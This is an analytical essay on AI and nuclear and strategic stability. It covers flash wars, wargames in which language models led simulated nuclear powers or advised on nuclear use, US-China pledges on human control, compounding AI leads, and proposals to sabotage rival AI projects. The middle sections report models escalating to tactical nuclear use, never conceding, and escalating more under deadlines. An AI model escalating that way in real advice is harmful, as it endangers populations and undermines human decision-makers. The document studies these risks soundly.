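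American planners take seriously the possibility that a conventional war between great powers could turn nuclear. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, as saying that if a war threatened to do so, the United States would focus on limited options with a chance of "favorably managing escalation." But nuclear-armed countries can exchange precise conventional strikes without escalating to nuclear war. In May 2025, India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting ended after a few days without nuclear use, though one case can't show how close the two countries came to it.

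### Flash war, unclear signals and shared errors

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can follow. His model is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Automated trading programs were reacting to price falls caused by other programs. Prices in a key futures market began to recover after the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds.

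In war, no third party can halt both sides' machines as a stock exchange can halt trading. Suppose two automated defences each answer an attack with 30 percent more force than they received. After ten responses, the force is nearly 14 times the original. The two governments would have ten hours to call each other if officers took an hour over each response, but only ten seconds if software took a second. Speed is dangerous mainly in combination with rules that escalate, because if each side's software answered with 10 percent less force than it received, the force would shrink to about a third of the original after ten responses.

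Each government can choose cautious rules for its own systems, but it cannot see the other's rules or test beforehand how the two sides' systems would interact. Trading programs trade with each other every working day, so their owners learn how they interact, but two countries' most advanced military systems might not interact under real pressure until a crisis.

Automation also makes actions harder to interpret. If a crewed ship rams another, somebody probably ordered it, but if an uncrewed boat does the same, the cause may be an order, a software fault or a hacker. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style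 safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that they urged both governments to prepare for such cases.

Similar systems may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each side's software misreads a certain kind of event as an attack 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, both sides misread the same event once in 10,000 times. If both models have the same flaw, perhaps because developers trained one on the other's answers, both sides misread it once in 100 times. A shared error is the worst case for crisis stability, because each side would see the other going on alert and take that as confirmation of an attack. Similarly, a government that uses one model to interpret both satellite and radar data may lose the independent check that helped in 1983.

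### A wargame with thinking machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND explored these problems in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players fought a simulated conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much freedom the systems had to act. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

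Some players gave their systems more freedom in order to show resolve. This resembles a tactic that Schelling made famous, in which a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so only the other can prevent a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments suggested that people may find an automated nuclear threat more believable because it leaves less room for human control. If so, governments may be tempted to automate even if they know it is dangerous.

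In the wargame, crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a country that puts its own people at risk looks more committed. Wong and colleagues called their work exploratory, and one game can show how unintended escalation might happen but not how often.

### Language models as leaders and advisers

Later researchers let AI systems make the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models. In each run, copies of one model led eight invented countries through 14 simulated days, choosing actions from a list that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Most models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the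 study is now mainly of historical interest. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple changes to the set-up substantially reduced escalation in the same kind of game.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew that this was an accident.

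| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons here are those used on or near the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland. The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated its choice from a step below.

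The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. No model used any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing badly. In Schelling's terms, the models had a high *m*, because one side's alarming move usually made the other side's next move more alarming.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without one, and lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won six of eight. If its six wins had fallen at random among those twelve games, all six would have landed in the deadline games about 3 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a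 model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may escalate when time is running out.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, studied models as advisers rather than as players. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. They put every version to eight American and Chinese models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

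The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in a particular crisis, a staff that asks it five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An officer who already favours a threat can then pick out the answer that supports it.

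The country being advised affected the models' choices more than added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

GPT-5.2, which took part in both experiments, used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen's questions. Repetition explains part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance on each turn gives about a 28 percent chance of at least one use over 16 turns. The rest is probably because Payne's models played to win against an opponent that remembered their moves, while Jensen's answered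 standalone questions.

### What simulated play can say about governments

None of these experiments measures how likely a government is to start a war. A model in a game has no population to lose, and it may have learned from novels and strategy books in which crises end in disaster. The game's designer also chooses what counts as winning. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games built to simulate combat for political questions about deterrence and escalation, which need different information.

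In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. But the experts were also playing a game, so they may not have acted as they would in a real crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that were better suited to finding causes, because CSIS randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games can isolate how that knowledge affected them, but can't show how it would affect a president.

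Simulations are better at finding faults in a particular system. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats a question or mentions a deadline, a military staff has good reason not to rely on the model, even if the simulation leaves out parts of a real crisis. Armed forces would have to repeat such tests for each new version, since results for one model don't carry over to its successor.

### Reasons to expect less danger

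AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions. It adds that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to give up such decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping, can order a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise treats people as the most essential element of nuclear command.

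AI could also make warning more reliable. If the system in the earlier example gave false alarms 0.1 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, leaders would face a tenth as many false alarms. Those that remained would be more convincing, because an alarm in a crisis would raise the estimated chance of attack from 5 percent to 98 percent, rather than to 84 percent. But both estimates are far above the 30 percent threshold, so the drop in the number of false alarms matters more.

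Automation may also give leaders more time. If software does in one minute what took analysts ten, a president gains nine minutes to think, unless someone demands a faster answer. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could wait without losing the ability to retaliate. Perimeter might also have deterred the United States, but the Soviet government kept it secret.

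Above all, even a few warheads on large cities would be a catastrophe, and more warheads would not add damage in proportion, so *C* stays close to *D* as long as a few missiles survive. If *C* is 90 and *D* is 100, a government should wait unless it is at least 90 percent sure of an attack. Schelling considered how many missiles a country would need for enough to survive and retaliate. If it wants ten to survive and the enemy can destroy 90 percent, it needs 100. If AI helps the enemy destroy 95 percent, it needs 200. A country can therefore restore deterrence by building more missiles or hiding them better, though a rival may see the build-up as a threat.

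These arguments are convincing for deliberate nuclear attacks between countries with large, well-hidden forces. They are weaker for conventional and cyber weapons, where *C* can be far below *D* and defences may have to react within seconds. If AI leads to nuclear war, it is more likely to do so through a fast conventional or cyber exchange that damages nuclear forces, after which people make the final decision with bad information and little time.

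### What governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the statement as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have now made a statement of this kind.

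RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications. A government could keep its promise while using AI to interpret warning data, estimate damage and draft options. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out more creative choices. A president with two minutes to pick from that menu would formally be in control but would have little time to consider anything the algorithm had left out.

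Little followed for almost two years. CNAS (2026) noted in May that Donald Trump and Xi had not discussed AI in depth when they met in October 2025, and that no further talks had taken place. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A working channel could help with the flash-war problem because a government whose uncrewed boat has malfunctioned could explain within minutes, although the other side would still have to believe the explanation.

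Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, the first phrase would rule out a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile without human approval, or a drone steering its last few hundred metres after jamming cuts its link. The second would allow both, along with the small automated clashes that could grow into a flash war. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

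These statements are political promises rather than treaties, and Perry World House notes that governments have not formally renounced letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Such a promise would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer weighs a recommendation before approving it, and a government could change its software settings during a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards. These might include a minimum time for human review, or a rule that two warning systems with no shared sensors or software must agree before leaders treat an attack as real. A government could adopt either rule alone, since each would reduce its own risk of acting on a false alarm.

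Wider talks have made less progress. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, records broad support in the UN General Assembly for work on these weapons. UN talks on them ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the text and left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

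Older nuclear agreements are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without agreement. Perry World House nevertheless sees AI as one of the more promising subjects for new nuclear agreements, because concern about it has already produced some cooperation. It also argues that AI's rapid progress is less of an obstacle than it seems, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough that rules agreed now would remain useful for years.

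## Whether an AI lead keeps growing or levels off

Rules that governments agree on now will stay useful for years only if the competition changes slowly enough, as it did with precision weapons. The American lead in those weapons did little to make American weapons laboratories faster than anyone else's, because a guided bomb cannot design its successor. An AI model can write code, run experiments and propose new training methods, so it may speed up work on both its own successor and new weapons. If that lets the leader pull further ahead every year, the competition may never mature, and the mature precision-strike regime would be a poor guide to it.

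### How a lead could compound

Progress is easiest to compare by how many months it would take at today's pace. If a rival starts six months behind and both sides keep today's pace, it stays six months behind.

Suppose AI speeds up research so that a country's pace doubles every six months once its models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level today and the rival reaches it six months later. The rival then follows the same path six months behind, but after two years that gap represents as much progress as 69 months of research at today's pace.

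A lead compounds in a stricter sense if being ahead makes the leader faster than the rival will be when it reaches the same level. For example, the leader might use profits from its better models to buy up scarce chips. If each month of lead makes the leader 5 percent faster, the lead *ℓ*, measured in months of progress, grows according to d*ℓ*/d*t* = 0.05*ℓ*, and a six-month lead becomes about 20 months after two years. But if copying the leader also makes the rival 8 percent faster for each month it is behind, the equation becomes d*ℓ*/d*t* = (0.05 − 0.08)*ℓ* and the lead shrinks.

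| Assumption | Lead after two years, in months of progress at today's pace | How long ago the leader was where the rival is now |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep today's pace | 6 | 6 months |
| Both accelerate, the rival six months later | 69 | 6 months |
| The lead speeds up the leader | 20 | 11 months |
| The lead speeds up the leader, but copying speeds up the rival more | 3 | 2.5 months |

The percentages are invented, so only the pattern matters. If both sides accelerate, the leader has a large advantage but only six months to use it before the rival has the same models. If being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, it can wait to use its advantage.

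Acceleration isn't guaranteed either, because research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, of the time the last one took. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months, which is impossible, so some limit, such as the supply of chips, would have to intervene. If the next doubling instead takes 1.8 times as much work, each one takes 20 percent longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research more and more.

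### What AI companies measured in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. It said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, simultaneously published a warning that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

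OpenAI's later figures, in which agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, measure how much work AI can take over, not how much faster the company's models are improving. METR's measurements are slightly more direct evidence of faster improvement, because the doubling time of its time horizons fell from about seven months to 3.6. METR also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. If AI were speeding up AI research, we would expect a shorter doubling time, but companies also spent much more on chips and staff over those years, which could have had the same effect.

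Google DeepMind looked directly for signs that AI was speeding up AI progress and did not find them. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, yet the laboratory's internal index of model capability had kept rising steadily. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

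A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been speaking more loosely in an interview. The two statements could also both be true. If AI speeds up research as fast as research gets harder, the index rises steadily, but it would have slowed without AI. A steady trend therefore rules out a large net acceleration but doesn't show that AI contributed nothing.

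Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

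Algorithms spread between rivals more easily than chips do. The earlier paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a rival whose algorithms are six months old needs √6, or about 2.4, times as many operations to get the same result. The rival can close that gap by learning the newer methods, but knowing how a chip factory works isn't enough to build one. If AI mainly produces better algorithms, the leader's gains should therefore spread to the rival. But if finding those algorithms takes huge numbers of experiments, the side with more chips will keep finding them first.

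So far the lag between American and Chinese models has not visibly grown. Public evidence suggests that copying and independent work have at least kept pace with any advantage the leaders get from their own AI. But that evidence would not show a widening gap between models that companies use only internally.

### The Gulf War as a model for an AI lead

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the best-known case that an AI lead would be decisive. He expects superintelligence to invent new military technology so fast that older armed forces become helpless, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more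 than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but a one-year lead would equal only ten. He also thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI improves explosively. For six months to equal 20 years, progress would have to run at 40 times the old pace.

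Aschenbrenner's example, the Gulf War, comes from the monopoly phase of precision strike. Krepinevich studied the same war a year after it ended and asked how long the near-monopoly could last. The victory helped end it, since Russia and China saw a revolutionary advance and gradually began to adapt their forces, as the historian Malkasian recounts. Later events have also weakened Aschenbrenner's more recent example. In April 2024, Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of the about 300 weapons that Iran launched. Two years later, Iran damaged American bases and aircraft across the region.

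The lopsided losses in 1991 also depended on Iraqi mistakes, which let the coalition's new weapons work almost as well as they had on test ranges. Coalition casualties would probably have been much higher against a more skilful defender.

Aschenbrenner can reasonably reply that the monopoly phase is the only one that matters if the leader uses it to stop rivals from catching up. The United States did not use its lead in the 1990s to stop Russia and China from building precision weapons. A country with superintelligence might disarm its rivals or impose rules on who may build such systems. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead partly so that it can set up a nonproliferation regime.

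Imposing such rules on a nuclear power would require overcoming its nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks this would probably be possible, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces from inside the country, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a well-prepared nuclear power could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated computer networks and other ways to deliver its warheads. The attacker also could not test its plan in real conditions. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon fails no more than 1 percent of the time, an engineer needs about 300 successful tests in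 a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. The attacker can run those tests on a range or in a simulation, but not against the enemy's own submarines.

Fearon's argument is stronger for any technology that engineers can now describe, but it can't rule out inventions that nobody has thought of, and Aschenbrenner relies partly on those. His claim is therefore hard to refute, but it also gives a government little to plan around. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that the claim could be dangerous even if it is false, because a government that believed it might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

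### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the decisive advantage seriously and argues that no great power would stand by while another gained a monopoly on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds a better one.

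Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project of this kind before it succeeds, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They reason that each side, knowing this, should hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Despite the similar names, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that can survive one. A country relying on MAIM threatens to act first, which works only while its rival's AI project stays vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are vulnerable now because advanced data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have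 lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A government would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as it would to sabotage, so it might as well try. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *q* the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *K* the harm that successful sabotage does to the racing country beyond the loss of the project. Racing is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qK*, that is, if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *K*). If *K* is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *K* equals *W*, a 50 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter, and if *K* is four times *W*, 20 percent is enough.

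A missile strike that destroys data centres worth billions of dollars has a high *K*, but it may also start a war. A quiet cyberattack is safer for the attacker but does less damage, so it deters less. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They recommend escalating in steps, alongside talks and inspections, to make a clumsy early attack less likely.

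In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, questioning whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds, and the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not the victim could identify the culprit. They are right about how the threat works, but untraceable sabotage is also hard to recognize as a warning. A company whose training run fails may blame a software fault and start again.

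In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cited American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of pre-emption. The United States and Israel have since fought a long war with Iran, and six months into it the fate of the programme was still unresolved. Data centres are easier to hit than buried centrifuges, but engineers can keep copies of a model and its code in many places. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a project than to end it, and a government that relied on sabotage might have to keep attacking.

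### Horowitz's three assumptions

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Horowitz discussed a Chinese strike to stop the United States from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He argued that such a strike makes sense only if the attacker believes that AGI is a finish line that brings a sudden jump in capability, that second place is worthless, and that it can see its rival's progress well enough to know what to hit and when. He doubts all three claims. Hendrycks and Khoja address each of them, though they were replying to other critics.

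Horowitz expects no single moment when AGI arrives, partly because people keep redefining AI to exclude whatever computers can already do. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, and propose fully automated AI research instead. That threshold is clearer, and although companies will reach it gradually, the effects can be sudden. Raising AI's share of the research from 50 to 90 percent leaves people a fifth as much to do, so the work can go five times as fast. Going from 90 to 99 percent makes it ten times faster again. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the speedup, but there could still be something like a finish line without any single breakthrough.

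Horowitz argues that attacking a nuclear power to avoid second place would make sense only if a government were almost certain that it could not catch up quickly, and probably also that its own nuclear weapons would become useless. If it had even a small doubt, it would do better to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI research is automated. The earlier calculation supports them on the size of the gap, since a six-month lead can come to equal years of progress. It gives less support to the idea that second place is worthless, because the follower still reaches the same level six months later unless the leader acts in the meantime.

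What the leader could do in six months depends on the weapon. It could use better hacking skills at once, but new missiles or drones would need factories, and the United States needs years just to replace the interceptors it fired at Iran. The follower might also catch up sooner. Aschenbrenner warned that somebody could pass on the essential recipe for a leading model in a one-hour call. In 2024 he thought that within a few years, the West's better algorithms might give it the same advantage as a computing cluster ten or even 100 times larger. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 15 months, which is longer than any of the current estimates of China's lag.

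Horowitz's doubts have the most support on the question of visibility. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Spies may know more than the public, but if progress comes mostly from better algorithms, satellites can't detect the most important changes.

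Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies already have orders to spy on rivals' technology, and that inspections could improve on what they find. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested where that threshold is. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts this would take months to years.

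A vague threat can discourage a rival from doing something both sides would recognise, such as shutting down a power grid. It works less well when neither side can tell whether the forbidden act has happened. Fear may then prompt an attack, much as in Schelling's model of two armed strangers. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that also includes Fearon's paper, sees this long period of uncertainty as the main danger and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Openness would help on either view, but speed would help only if it shortened the period of uncertainty.

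Horowitz thinks theft and covert sabotage are more likely than a surprise war, and that AI companies are probably under daily cyberattack already. He also warns that high-quality sabotage is rare. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was very hard to carry out.

### Breaking out of a mature regime

The nearest parallel in precision strike is Krepinevich's question, at the end of his 2014 study, of whether a mature regime would last. He thinks it far from clear that the regime would become a "new normal", which he defines as one whose main features endure for a decade or more. Some naval powers would have a strong incentive to escape it, and advances in AI, cyber weapons, lasers or nuclear weapons might let them move freely at sea again.

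He considers four methods. A navy could damage the enemy's scouting, or get the enemy to use up its long-range weapons on decoys and hardened bases. It could accept very heavy losses to win quickly, as Britain did to keep Malta supplied in the Second World War. Or it could stay at a distance and cut off the enemy's trade.

None of these produces a permanent monopoly. Krepinevich compares an attack on scouting to throwing sand in someone's eyes, because the enemy's sight will recover. A fleet has to use the gap while it lasts. In April 1942 an American carrier got within about 650 miles of Japan and launched 16 bombers at Tokyo, roughly 250 miles earlier than planned because a picket boat had spotted the force. The raid did trivial damage but made Japan bring ships and aircraft home. By analogy, a country with a sudden lead in AI might gain a period of freedom to act rather than lasting control.

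Krepinevich's choice between quick and slow methods also applies to AI. It makes sense for a navy to accept heavy losses for a quick result when delay weakens its position, and to use a blockade when delay strengthens it. American chip controls resemble a blockade, and they work best if the American lead grows while they are in force. A Chinese government that expected to catch up could be patient, but one that believed the lead was compounding would expect its position to worsen and have more reason to try something drastic. The belief that leads compound can therefore make a rivalry more dangerous even if it is false.

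But his escape routes mostly depend on technology from outside the regime, which one side might develop before the other. A breakout through AI would start from a technology both rivals already have. If one navy used a better model to find a way to hide from satellites, the other could use its own model to look for the same method, and would at least know that such a method existed.

### Electricity or nuclear weapons

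People who doubt the comparison with precision weapons usually prefer one of two others. In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI to electricity. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. They argue that countries with a strong industrial base in such a technology benefit most, and that its effects on armed forces are broad, come partly through gains in civilian productivity, and take a long time to appear. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but electric motors did not take over American factories until the 1920s. Horowitz similarly thinks it is a mistake to look for AI's equivalent of the stealth bomber.

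Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the nuclear comparison because they expect that superintelligence held by only one country would threaten the survival of the others. The nuclear and precision-strike comparisons lead to different predictions.

| Question | If AI is like nuclear weapons | If AI is like electricity |
|---|---|---|
| How does it arrive? | Suddenly, with a test that everyone recognises | Gradually, with no clear date |
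| When does it affect war? | At once, through a few weapons | Over decades, through thousands of uses |
| Who gains most? | The first to have it, until a rival has it too | The country with the broadest industry and skills |
| What do rivals do? | Threaten, consider a preventive attack, negotiate limits | Invest in industry and training |
| Can inspectors monitor it? | Yes, by tracking special materials and plants | Hardly, because civilian and military uses look alike |

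The comparison with electricity fits how armed forces have used AI so far. Maven improved many steps of an existing process, and connecting old databases has taken years. The comparison also fits how hard AI is to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could verify limits only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by using special hardware.

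The politics of AI look more like those of nuclear weapons than those of electrification. The United States withholds advanced chips from China, and serious writers discuss bombing data centres, whereas governments did not threaten to bomb one another's power stations to prevent electrification. These reactions show that officials fear a decisive advantage, but they are weaker evidence that one is coming.

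Nuclear weapons were far more powerful than precision weapons, but the advantage they gave also levelled off, so nuclear history supports the idea of a permanent lead less than the comparison suggests. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Once both countries had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, a larger arsenal added little safety.

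AI might help design better AI, which could make a lead compound. Electricity, nuclear weapons and precision weapons could not improve themselves in this way, so choosing between their histories cannot show whether an AI lead will keep growing. Measurements of how fast AI research is progressing and how long rivals take to match each new model are better evidence.
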